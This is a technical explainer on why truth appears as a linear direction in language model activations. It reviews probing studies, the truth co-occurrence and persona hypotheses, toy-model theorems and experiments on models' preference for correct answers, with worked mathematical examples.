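# Why truth might be linearly encoded in language models, and whether the same explanation covers deception, harmfulness and goals

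## What does it mean for a model to encode truth as a direction?

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers on the way to predicting the next word. In many such models, a very simple classifier can separate true statements from false ones using these numbers alone, because the two groups lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary. Researchers call the direction from the false side to the true side a truth direction. A dependable truth direction could reveal when a model outputs a claim that it internally represents as false. It is puzzling that such a direction exists, because developers do not label most training text as true or false, and the training objective rewards only good guesses about the next word.

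### Activations and probes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training penalizes the model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next in the training text. This penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is about 0.69 for p = 0.5 and about 0.11 for p = 0.9. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each of the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) by a small amount in the direction that lowers the average loss.

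Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, the model computes a vector of numbers called the activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. Attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of vectors computed at the current and earlier positions and adding the result to the current activation, so the activation at a sentence's full stop can carry information about the whole sentence. Layer normalisation, in its simplest form, rescales an activation to a fixed length before further use, which preserves only its direction. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

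To find out whether activations carry some property, researchers collect activations for labelled examples and train a linear probe on them, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the probe as

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the activation at the final token of a statement, μ is the average activation over the training examples, and w is the truth direction at that layer, a vector with one learned weight per coordinate. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

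### The finding

Several groups had trained truth probes by 2023, and critics had pointed out that some of the probes failed on statements containing the word "not". In response, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used deliberately simple statements in *The Geometry of Truth*, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", translations of Spanish words, comparisons between two numbers, and negated versions of some of these. They ran the statements through three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2. When they plotted the activations of the two larger models along the two directions of greatest variation, the true statements were visibly separate from the false ones.

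Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on statements about Spanish translations. In the two larger models, every probing technique scored above 95%. This transfer between topics was the more surprising result, because number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary have little in common except that each statement is true or false.

Plausibility alone does not account for the probes' results. Marks and Tegmark checked this using datasets in which true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. For example, LLaMA-2-70B rates "France" the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. Across their negated city statements, truth and probability correlate at −0.63. Probes they trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

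They also added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, which moved the 13-billion-parameter model's TRUE-or-FALSE answer up to 85% of the way to the answer it gives on true statements. This is some evidence that later layers use the direction. The evidence is weaker because a direction taken from the likely-versus-unlikely text moved the same model's answer 70% of the way, on a test set where truth and probability nearly coincide.

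The datasets also did not all share one axis. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true statements was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, but it was the same for both in the 70-billion-parameter model.

Newer models show the same basic pattern. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) reports that a linear classifier was over 95% accurate in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements in Llama-3.3-70B. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.95 within each type and transferred well among the five, but not to every kind of lie.

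### What "true" can mean here

In these experiments, "true" can mean agreement with the world, with the majority of the training text, or with what the model has memorised. The labels record agreement with the world. Marks and Tegmark study only whether statements are factually true, and Poulis and colleagues count a statement as true when it matches the dataset's answer key. Ravfogel and colleagues use the majority sense, defining a subject's true attribute in their artificial data as the one that most often accompanies it. The mechanism they propose compares the attribute in the text with the one the model has stored for that subject, so strictly it would detect a mismatch with memory. This last point is an inference, since their description does not make the distinction.

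"Paris is in France" is true in all three senses. But a statement can be true in one sense and false in another when most documents repeat a false date for a battle, or when the right date appears too rarely for the model to store it. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "widely believed". A probe trained only on statements where the senses coincide might be tracking any of them. This matters because a fact-checker needs to track agreement with the world, while a lie detector needs to track agreement with what the model has stored.

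### Linearly separable and linearly encoded

"Linear" is also ambiguous. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) gives the standard definition of its weaker sense. A property is linearly separable over a set of activations if there are weights w and a threshold θ such that w · h > θ for every activation h with the property and w · h < θ for every activation without it. This definition constrains only which side of the boundary each activation falls on, not how far or in which direction an activation moves when the property changes.

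A property is linearly encoded when changing it shifts the activation in the same direction whatever the context. An invented example with two-number activations shows the difference:

| Context | False statement | True statement | Shift from false to true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Translations | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |

A threshold of 3 on 2x + y separates true from false statements in both contexts, because the value is 4 for both true statements and at most 2 for both false ones. Truth is therefore linearly separable, but it is not linearly encoded, because it moves the activation rightwards in one context and upwards in the other. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), a paper on image models, describes similar two-dimensional sets of points that are perfectly separable but do not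 decompose into one fixed vector per concept value.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn the stronger notion into a number. Their abstraction score is the cosine similarity between a concept's directions in two contexts:

α = (u₁ · u₂) / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖),

where u₁ and u₂ run from the average "false" activation to the average "true" one in each context. A score of 1 means that the concept is perfectly linearly encoded, 0 means that the two directions are perpendicular, and −1 means that they are opposite. In the table above the score is 0.

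The score α also determines how well a probe transfers. Suppose a probe uses the direction u₁ from the first context, and its outputs in the second context, after re-centring there, are normally distributed within each class with standard deviation σ₂. Yang and colleagues show that its error rate in the second context is then about Φ(−α‖u₂‖/2σ₂), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept's shift in the second context, ‖u₂‖, is four times σ₂, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 0, and 98% at α = −1. High accuracy within one topic is therefore compatible with any score, and transfer from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary is better evidence of linear encoding than any within-topic result. This inference combines the formula with Marks and Tegmark's experiment.

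### A label that no flat boundary can separate

Some properties are not linearly separable, and truth could easily have been one of them. For example, two features can describe a statement about which country a city is in: x is 1 if the city is in the country named, y is 1 if the statement contains "not", and each is 0 otherwise. The statement is true exactly when x and y differ, so no straight line in the x-y plane separates the true statements from the false ones.

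| x (city matches country) | y (contains "not") | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | false |
| 1 | 1 | false |
| 1 | 0 | true |
| 0 | 1 | true |

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, in which the label depends on whether two features match, not on either feature alone. No straight line separates the true points from the false ones. If two points lie on one side of a line, so does their midpoint. The two true points and the two false points have the same midpoint, (½, ½), so that point would have to lie on both sides of any line that separated them.

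A model whose activations held only x and y would therefore have no truth direction that covers both plain and negated statements. If the model also computes a third coordinate, z = xy, then x + y − 2z is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Linear separability at a given layer can thus result from non-linear computation in earlier layers.

Interactions of this kind are also what lowers the abstraction score. Code the concept as s = ±1 and the context as c = ±1. Yang and colleagues split the average activation into a constant, a part sa that depends on the concept, a part cb that depends on the context, and an interaction part scd, where a, b and d are vectors. Switching s from −1 to +1 shifts the activation by 2(a + d) in one context and 2(a − d) in the other. If a and d are perpendicular, which they assume, the score works out to

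α = (‖a‖² − ‖d‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖d‖²).

Without an interaction the score is 1, and with an interaction as large as the concept's own part it is 0.

The same activations can look linear or non-linear depending on which concept a researcher labels. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a transformer trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while linear probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The survey does not put it this way, but a stone's colour is an XOR of whose stone it is and whose turn it is.

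Linear readability can also mislead, because it can arise with little help from training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed points from a two-dimensional square through networks with random, untrained weights and then fitted a linear map to recover the original coordinates. With about 100 hidden units, the recovery was nearly perfect. Yet the two coordinates accounted for only about 20% of the variation in the untrained networks' outputs, against 99% in a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights. An untrained language model has no stored facts, so a probe could hardly use it to tell whether Paris is in France. But once a model has computed the information needed to judge truth, its high-dimensional activations might make the judgement linearly readable even if nothing in training specifically favoured a truth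 direction. This is an inference from the paper's results, which come from simulations and image models rather than language models.

### Why one solution and not another

Training data rarely determine a single set of weights. Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁ + 2w₂, and the correct answer is 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit exactly, as do infinitely many others. Gradient descent on the squared error, started from (0, 0) with small steps, arrives at (1, 2). Every update is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2) and reach the solution closest to the origin, even though the squared error is the same for every exact solution. Implicit bias is this tendency of a training method to select some solutions over others that fit equally well.

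The starting point matters because weights that begin at (3, 1) already fit and stay there. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) shows that, for certain simple networks with several layers, the selected solution depends on the initial weights, the step size and the path that training takes. Probes are usually trained with logistic regression. As Marks and Tegmark note, on separable data it converges to the max-margin solution, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes.

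### Three separate questions

To explain truth directions, we have to explain why a model would represent truth at all, how it computes the representation, and why the representation is linear. Ravfogel and colleagues explicitly ask the first two questions, and separately say that researchers do not understand well why linear representations emerge in hidden layers.

A language model may predict text better by tracking latent variables, which are properties that never appear as tokens, such as an author's reliability. The truth co-occurrence hypothesis holds that true statements tend to appear with true ones and false statements with false ones. If so, a model would have a reason to represent truth, but not necessarily as a direction. It could reduce its loss just as much by storing truth as an XOR of two coordinates, provided that later layers could decode it.

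A mechanistic explanation of how the model computes truth identifies which attention and normalisation steps turn "Paris" and "Spain" into a signal of mismatch. Even a complete description of this circuit would not explain why training produced it instead of another circuit that predicts text equally well. It also would not show whether the signal has the same direction for statements about cities as for statements about chemistry.

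Theorems on the implicit bias of gradient descent address why a model would encode a concept linearly. They assume that the concept already matters for the training task, so they don't explain why the model would learn it in the first place. A concept can also be useful without being encoded linearly. Lee and colleagues give the example of days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They treat it as an open problem why a given concept is linear in one model, layer and dataset but not in another.

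## Why would predicting text reward a model for tracking truth?

If a writer has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, a sentence about the shape of the Earth is more likely to end with "flat". Ravfogel and colleagues use this example to motivate the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that false claims tend to appear together. If so, a model that detects the first one can better predict the later ones, so training rewards it for tracking truth.

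### The persona hypothesis

An earlier paper, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023), treats internet text as the output of many "agents", such as the BBC or a conspiracy website, each with its own beliefs and writing style. No agent is right about everything, so a model with a general notion of truth must connect agents that are truthful about different subjects. The persona hypothesis is that a model can do this when truthful agents share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The model infers from the context which group the author belongs to, represents that group in its activations, and continues the text accordingly.

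Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions, using questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained linear probes on Alpaca's activations for each question, before it had produced an answer. The best probe predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 65%, which is not far above chance. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. On the remaining questions, which concern unrelated facts, the share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, according to a language model trained to judge truthfulness. Fine-tuning on false answers instead reduced it to 10%.

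Joshi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning selects a persona that the model already represents. But they acknowledge that many of the questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so some of the gain may come from the model simply learning to answer "no". On a second set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, with error margins of about 10 points. Untruthful fine-tuning had a much clearer effect, lowering the score to 31%.

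The researchers also built an artificial dataset of arithmetic equations. Each operator had two interpretations, such as addition and subtraction, and they chose one at random to count as true. Each equation began with a token naming the agent that wrote it. In one version of the data, two agents used the true interpretation at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. Probes predicted truthful answers better in the first version. In a related experiment, the researchers gave a model examples of a new agent using the true interpretation of three operators. The model extended this behaviour to a fourth operator only when the training data contained a group of consistently truthful agents.

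A model can recognise a persona by its style or, in the arithmetic world, by a token that gives the author's name. Ravfogel and colleagues remove these cues by using the same vocabulary and format for true and false sequences, so a model can detect a false claim only by comparing it with what it has memorised. The persona hypothesis can include this case, since agreement on facts is one of the features that agents might share.

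A model that had learned only to recognise reliable-sounding prose would classify a falsehood written in an encyclopaedic style as true. It also could not separate Marks and Tegmark's true statements about cities from the false ones, because both follow the same template. This suggests that style alone cannot explain truth directions, though neither paper makes the comparison.

### A world in which truth carries over

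Ravfogel and colleagues generate training data based on the hypothesis. Each training example is a sequence x, y, x′, y′, where x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris". A fixed rule g assigns each subject x one correct attribute, g(x).

For each example, the generator draws a hidden truth bit T, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T = 1, both attributes are correct, so y = g(x) and y′ = g(x′). If T = 0, the generator draws both attributes at random from all K attributes, regardless of the subjects. T is the only link between the two claims in an example.

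The question is how much a model gains from T when it predicts y′. First take a model that has memorised g but ignores the first claim. For this model, the correct attribute has probability

q = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K,

because a random draw is also correct one time in K. Each of the K − 1 wrong attributes has probability r = (1 − ρ)/K. The lowest average loss the model can reach is the entropy of this distribution:

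L₀ = −q log q − (K − 1) r log r.

Now give the model access to T. When T = 1 it can predict y′ with certainty, so its loss is 0. When T = 0 every attribute is equally likely and its loss is log K. The average is

L_T = (1 − ρ) log K.

Substituting for r and subtracting gives the saving:

L₀ − L_T = −q log q − (1 − ρ)(1 − 1/K) log(1 − ρ) − ((1 − ρ)/K) log K.

As K grows, q approaches ρ and the last term vanishes. What remains is the binary entropy of ρ:

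H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

This is the uncertainty in a single draw of T. Base-2 logarithms give it in bits, and one bit equals a loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms. The saving is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is one bit. It falls to 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

When ρ = 0.99, false sequences make up only 1% of the data but account for more than 80% of the saving. On a true sequence, a model without T gives the correct attribute a probability of about 99% when it could have given 100%, which adds only 0.014 bits to the loss. On a false sequence, it gives each wrong attribute a probability 100 times too low, which adds 6.6 bits.

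### What one claim reveals about the next

A real model never observes T. It reads y and can compare it with g(x). If the two differ, T must be 0. If they match, Bayes' rule gives

P(T = 1 | y = g(x)) = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Ravfogel and colleagues used K = 512 attributes in their main experiments. A match then multiplies the odds that T = 1 by 512, so one claim reveals T almost completely. The table applies the formulas above with K = 512. Its fourth column, which is not from the paper, gives the saving available to a model that must infer T from the first claim.

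| ρ | Saving as K grows, H₂(ρ) | Saving with T given, K = 512 | Saving with T inferred, K = 512 | P(T = 1) after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 bits | 0.990 bits | 0.980 bits | 99.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.722 bits | 0.717 bits | 0.712 bits | 99.95% |
| 0.99 | 0.081 bits | 0.080 bits | 0.080 bits | 99.998% |

A model must memorise the individual facts in g before it can use the truth bit, because without them it cannot distinguish a match from a mismatch.

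The toy world also makes unreliable authors unusually easy to detect. Real unreliable authors get most things right, and their correct statements look like anyone else's. If authors with T = 0 gave the correct attribute half the time instead of once in 512, a match at ρ = 0.8 would raise the probability that T = 1 from 80% to only 89%. A model could still accumulate evidence over a long document, but that evidence would be about the source's reliability. In the toy world, this is almost the same as the truth of each claim. In ordinary text, a single source can mix true and false claims in any paragraph.

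### Do false claims cluster in real text?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on the dataset from *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a set of articles in which mentions of events are labeled for whether the event happened. They kept the 71,274 mentions in 2,913 articles whose labels were certain one way or the other. Of these, 2.09% were "certain-false". If the labels were independent, two mentions would both be certain-false with probability 0.0209² ≈ 0.00044. For two mentions from the same article, the observed probability was 0.0009, about twice as high. With a sample this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

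Twice a very small number is still a very small number, though. From these figures we can compute how much one label reveals about another. Both mentions are certain-false with probability 0.0009, only the first with probability 0.0200, only the second with probability 0.0200, and neither with probability 0.9591. The mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] ≈ 0.0003 bits.

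If the two labels always agreed, as they nearly do in the toy world, the result would be 0.146 bits, about 500 times as large. One certain-false mention raises the chance that another is certain-false from 2.1% to 4.3%, whereas in the toy world with ρ = 0.99, one wrong attribute raises the chance of a second from 1% to 99.8%.

A model could combine hints from a whole article. The average article has about 24 mentions labeled certain, but even if each of the others contributed the full 0.0003 bits, the total would be only about 0.007 bits. Ravfogel and colleagues found that a truth encoding emerged in a small transformer at ρ = 0.999, where the saving is 0.011 bits. So a weak incentive can be enough, at least when nothing else competes for the model's capacity, but the incentive from a single MAVEN-FACT label is about 40 times weaker still.

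A more basic problem is that the labels record whether, according to the text, an event happened or will happen, not whether the text is true. Li and colleagues define certain-false as "certain not to happen or have happened", and they told annotators to judge from the text alone. In one of their examples, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false because the driver did not stop, even though the sentence may be true. If an article wrongly stated that a battle took place, the annotators would mark the battle as certain-true.

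The labels therefore mark events that an article presents as not having happened, rather than statements that are false. These events might well cluster in articles about failed rescues or cancelled elections, even if the authors were reliable. The annotation rules could add to the clustering, because one of them passes the certain-false label from an event to the events that the dataset lists as its preconditions, which creates pairs within the same article.

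Ravfogel and colleagues present the MAVEN-FACT figures as evidence that false assertions cluster. Given these definitions, I don't think the figures can show that, and they don't count against the hypothesis either. A proper test would check claims against outside sources and measure whether the false ones fall in the same documents. Pretrained models provide some indirect support, since Llama-3-8B becomes less likely to answer correctly after reading false sentences.

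### When falsehoods are coherent

False sequences in the toy world are random, but most falsehoods that people write down are much more predictable. Moon-landing sceptics repeat the same few claims, and every copy of an outdated textbook gives the same wrong answer. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real false claims have their own distribution and say they used random ones for simplicity.

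Suppose we change the generator so that when T = 0, the attributes follow a second fixed rule f, which always disagrees with g. A model that has memorised both rules and has access to T predicts y′ perfectly. Without T, its best possible loss is H₂(ρ), so access to T lowers the loss by exactly that amount. The model therefore still has an incentive to track T when falsehoods are coherent. But at ρ = 0.5, exchanging f and g would produce the same distribution of training data, so g can't be identified as the true rule from the data. The model lowers its loss only by tracking which rule applies.

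With more than one false system, training would reward a model more for identifying which system a text follows than for tracking only whether the text is true. Suppose four rules are equally common and only one is true. Knowing which rule applies saves 2 bits, while knowing only whether the true rule applies saves 0.81 bits. These calculations extend the paper's generator and do not appear in the paper.

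Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic world already has this symmetry, because they chose at random which interpretation to call true. Their probes show that a model can distinguish two groups of agents, but cannot show that it has any basis for deciding which is right.

Something else would have to single out the truth. True claims might be more common than false ones, or fact-checking sites might label enough claims for a model to learn the difference, as Joshi and colleagues suggest. True answers might also be easier to learn, since correct arithmetic follows a few general rules, while a model has to memorise random mistakes one by one.

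### Do models prefer correct answers at equal frequency?

Krestnikov (2026) tested this last possibility in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a single-author preprint. He trained transformers from scratch on mathematical problems with worked solutions. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Correct and incorrect answers are therefore equally frequent, so frequency can't explain a model's preference for either.

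Measuring a preference fairly is harder than it looks. The usual method compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Suppose a mistake can take 12 forms. A model that merely reproduces the overall frequencies gives the correct answer 50% and each wrong form about 4%, so it wins every comparison without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

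share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

With random errors, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. A second corpus with a different generator gave 59.4%. The usual pairwise comparison gave 87.4% for the first of these models, which exaggerated the preference (the excess over 50%) about fourfold. Smaller models showed no preference on the main corpus, with shares from 18.6% to 44.1%. Part of that shortfall is an artefact, because small models also assign probability to wrong answers that never occurred in training.

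In a second condition, Krestnikov replaced the random errors with one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. The correct solution then had no advantage at any size. The models preferred it in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs, and in closer to 50% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. When the false rule was more common than the correct one, the models favored the false rule. At a ratio of 60 to 40, they preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs.

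One exception, from a separate experiment, was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in each problem. Models of every size favored the correct answer over this rule, with a correct share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters. So coherence alone does not determine whether a false rule can compete with the truth. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the exception.

### Predictable mistakes

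Another control tests whether it matters that a model can predict which mistake will appear. The possible wrong answers stay the same, about 17 per problem, but the rule for choosing one varies. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determines the mistake. Harder versions use the sum of two or three last digits, and another uses a calculation that the models never learned. The table gives the results for models with 474 million parameters on problems they had not seen in training.

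| How the corpus selects the wrong answer | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By a calculation the models did not learn | 54.8% |
| By the sum of three digits | 48.8% |
| By the sum of two digits | 49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.4% |

The correct answer loses its advantage as the mistakes become easier to predict. The difference between random selection and selection by one digit also held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

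The drop below 50% could mean that the models gave the false answers more probability or that they gave the correct ones less, and Krestnikov did not save the data needed to tell which. The training corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer that the one-digit rule selected.

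Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper. The most important was that models prefer the truth more strongly when the false system takes more information to describe. In one experiment, increasing the number of competing false rules from one to two raised pairwise accuracy from 47% to 79%, which seemed to support this claim. But on the neutral measure, the share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second experiment, which gave a single false rule more constants to store, failed in a similar way. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference for correct answers exists at every model size. Despite the paper's title, compression now only motivates the experiments, which do not establish it as a mechanism.

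### From preferences to directions

Krestnikov measured the probabilities that models assign to answers and did not probe their activations, so the models' preference for correct answers doesn't show that they have a truth direction. A model could reach a share of 59% just by learning correct arithmetic better than it learns random mistakes, without representing any solution as true or false.

A model with no preference for true answers may still have a truth direction. If it splits its probability evenly between a correct answer and a coherent false one, it has to compute both, and may represent the difference between them clearly. In Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, probes could read both the truthful and the untruthful answer from the activations before the model produced either. The model's output depended on which agent was speaking.

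The experiments also do not test the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Krestnikov describes no link between the correctness of one problem and that of the next, and without such a link a model cannot use one mistake to predict another.

The results do bear on what a truth direction would represent. In Ravfogel and colleagues' setup, false claims are also unpredictable, so a direction that separates true from false might equally be separating claims that fit a learned rule from claims that fit none. Coherent falsehoods can distinguish these two readings because they are false but follow a rule. One could train the toy model with the second rule f in place of random attributes, add a third rule, and check whether a probe trained to separate claims that follow g from claims that follow f places those that follow the third rule on the false side. If it does not, the direction identifies a particular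 body of claims rather than falsehood in general.

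## How does a one-layer transformer turn a mismatch into a truth direction?

To use the truth bit in the toy world, a model has to compare the first claim's attribute with the one it has memorised for that subject. Ravfogel and colleagues built a transformer with one attention layer and one normalisation step, small enough that we can follow this comparison one coordinate at a time. A true claim produces a shorter vector than a false one, and the model's truth direction measures that length.

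### The parts of the model

Suppose there are K subjects and K attributes, and each attribute belongs to exactly one subject. Every activation has 4K + 3 coordinates: 2K input coordinates, one per token, record the current token; three position coordinates record its place in the sequence; and 2K output coordinates hold the scores for the next token. The vector e(z) has a 1 at token z's input coordinate and 0 everywhere else. The vectors u(z) and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are defined the same way, for z's output coordinate and the three position coordinates.

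At position t, where the model is reading token z_t, it computes

v = e(z_t) + p_t + (1/t) Σ W(e(z_s) + p_s), summed over s = 1, …, t.

The first two terms carry the current token and its position forward unchanged. The last term is attention, which gives equal weight to every token up to the current one, whereas a normal transformer learns these weights. Training changes only the value matrix W. The model then divides v by its length ‖v‖, reads the scores from the output coordinates, and applies softmax to them.

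### How a match cancels

After training, W has a regular structure. For a subject x and an attribute y it is approximately

W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y),

where all four coefficients are positive and g⁻¹(y) is the subject to which y belongs. The first line is the model's memory: "France" raises the score for "Paris". It also lowers France's own input coordinate. The second line does the reverse, since "Paris" lowers the score for "Paris" and raises France's input coordinate.

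Adding the two lines gives what attention contributes, up to the averaging factor, once the model has read both tokens:

W(e(x) + e(y)) = −α₁ e(x) + α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁ u(g(x)) − β₂ u(y).

If y is the memorised attribute, then g⁻¹(y) = x and g(x) = y, so the terms cancel in pairs. If it isn't, all four terms fall on different coordinates, so none cancel. The squared length of this sum is therefore smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a match.

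W also acts on the position vectors. This raises the scores of all attributes and lowers those of all subjects, or the reverse, depending on which kind of token comes next. At the attribute token, the shifts from the first two positions have opposite signs and sizes γ₁ and γ₂, so they cancel when γ₁ = γ₂.

As a numerical example, the table shows v at the attribute token for "France, Paris" and "France, Madrid" when all the α and β coefficients are 1 and γ₁ = γ₂. Attention averages over two tokens, so each token's contribution is weighted by 1/2.

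| Coordinate | France, Paris (true) | France, Madrid (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Input coordinate of the attribute itself | 1 | 1 |
| Second position, p₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Input, France | −½ + ½ = 0 | −½ |
| Input, Spain | 0 | ½ |
| Output, Paris | ½ − ½ = 0 | ½ |
| Output, Madrid | 0 | −½ |
| Squared length | 2 | 3 |
| p₂ after normalisation | 1/√2 = 0.707 | 1/√3 = 0.577 |

Before normalisation, the p₂ coordinate is 1 whether the pair is true or false. Afterwards it equals 1/‖v‖, so it is larger for the shorter vector. A probe that thresholds this coordinate alone at 0.64 separates every true pair from every false one.

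The paper's printed formula gives a squared length of 6 for the false pair, but the correct value is 3. The formula leaves out the factor of ¼ that comes from squaring the ½ in the average, even though the paper's expression for the vector includes the ½. The error also affects the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The theorem's formula gives a margin of at least 0.149 for these coefficients, but the corrected margin for the p₂ probe is 0.065. The argument still holds because the false vector is still the longer one.

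### Why the model needs normalisation

The first part of Theorem 2 in the paper is that without normalisation, no linear probe at the attribute token can separate true pairs from false ones, whatever values W contains. The proof needs only four sequences: "France, Paris", "Spain, Madrid", "France, Madrid" and "Spain, Paris". With uniform attention, v is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute. The vectors for the two true sequences therefore have the same sum as the vectors for the two false ones, because each sum includes the parts for France, Spain, Paris and Madrid once. This means the true and false vectors have the same midpoint, so no flat boundary can separate them, just as in the XOR pattern, with subject and attribute as the two features.

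The second part is that, with normalisation, a linear separator exists whenever α₁α₂ + β₁β₂ is not zero. The separator uses the p₂ coordinate, as in the example. The same argument applies one token later, at the second subject x′, where the model uses the result.

Normalisation can do this because it is nonlinear. *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* (Ni, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric solution to XOR that uses the same trick. Rotating the four XOR points by 45° and setting the second coordinate to 0.5 moves (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 0.5) and the other two to (±0.707, 0.5). Rescaling every point to length 1 then makes the second coordinate 1 for the first pair and 0.577 for the second. As in the toy model, a constant coordinate becomes informative because the other coordinates differ in size.

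Ni and colleagues also prove that a network made only of linear maps and normalisation layers can fit any two-class labelling of m points, with three neurons per layer and depth proportional to m. Their proof covers standard layer normalisation, which subtracts the average coordinate before rescaling. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them.

### A direction that measures length

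The truth direction in this model measures how much of the activation is left over after the subject's and attribute's contributions partly or fully cancel, rather than storing a fact about the claim. Anything else that changes the amount left over would also change the measurement.

The formulas also cover subjects and attributes that the model has not memorised, which W maps to zero, though the paper does not discuss this case. If only the subject is unfamiliar, the attribute's two terms have nothing to cancel, so the squared length is 2.5 and the reading is 0.632, just on the false side of the threshold. If both are unfamiliar, nothing is left over and the reading is 0.707, the same as for a true claim. The probe therefore detects a conflict with memory, and it classifies a claim as true when the model has no relevant memory.

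Theorem 2 establishes only linear separability. Whether truth is also linearly encoded depends on what counts as a context. If each attribute is its own context, the shift from the average false claim about Paris to the true one has a component of 0.130 along p₂, which every attribute shares, and components of 0.289 along coordinates specific to Paris and France. For two different attributes and large K, the abstraction score is only about 0.08.

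Suppose instead that the contexts are two topics with 100 facts each, and that false claims stay within their topic. The parts specific to individual facts then average out, and the score rises to 0.99. Two topics can therefore appear to share almost the same truth direction even when individual facts within them move in nearly perpendicular directions. Both figures come from extending the worked example and are not results from the paper.

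### What the model does with the signal

A truth signal is useful at the second subject because the model is about to predict the second attribute. Theorem 1 shows that the correct attribute, g(x′), scores higher than every other token after a true first claim, but only ties with the highest-scoring other token after a false one.

Suppose the second subject is "Italy", all α and β coefficients are still 1, and the position terms cancel here too. After "France, Paris", the only nonzero output coordinate belongs to "Rome". After "France, Madrid", the memory of "Paris" has not cancelled, so "Paris" and "Rome" have equal scores. In their experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues multiply the normalised scores by the square root of the number of coordinates. With 512 subjects and 512 attributes, this gives "Rome" a probability of 99.4% after the true claim, while "Rome" and "Paris" each get 49.4% after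 the false one.

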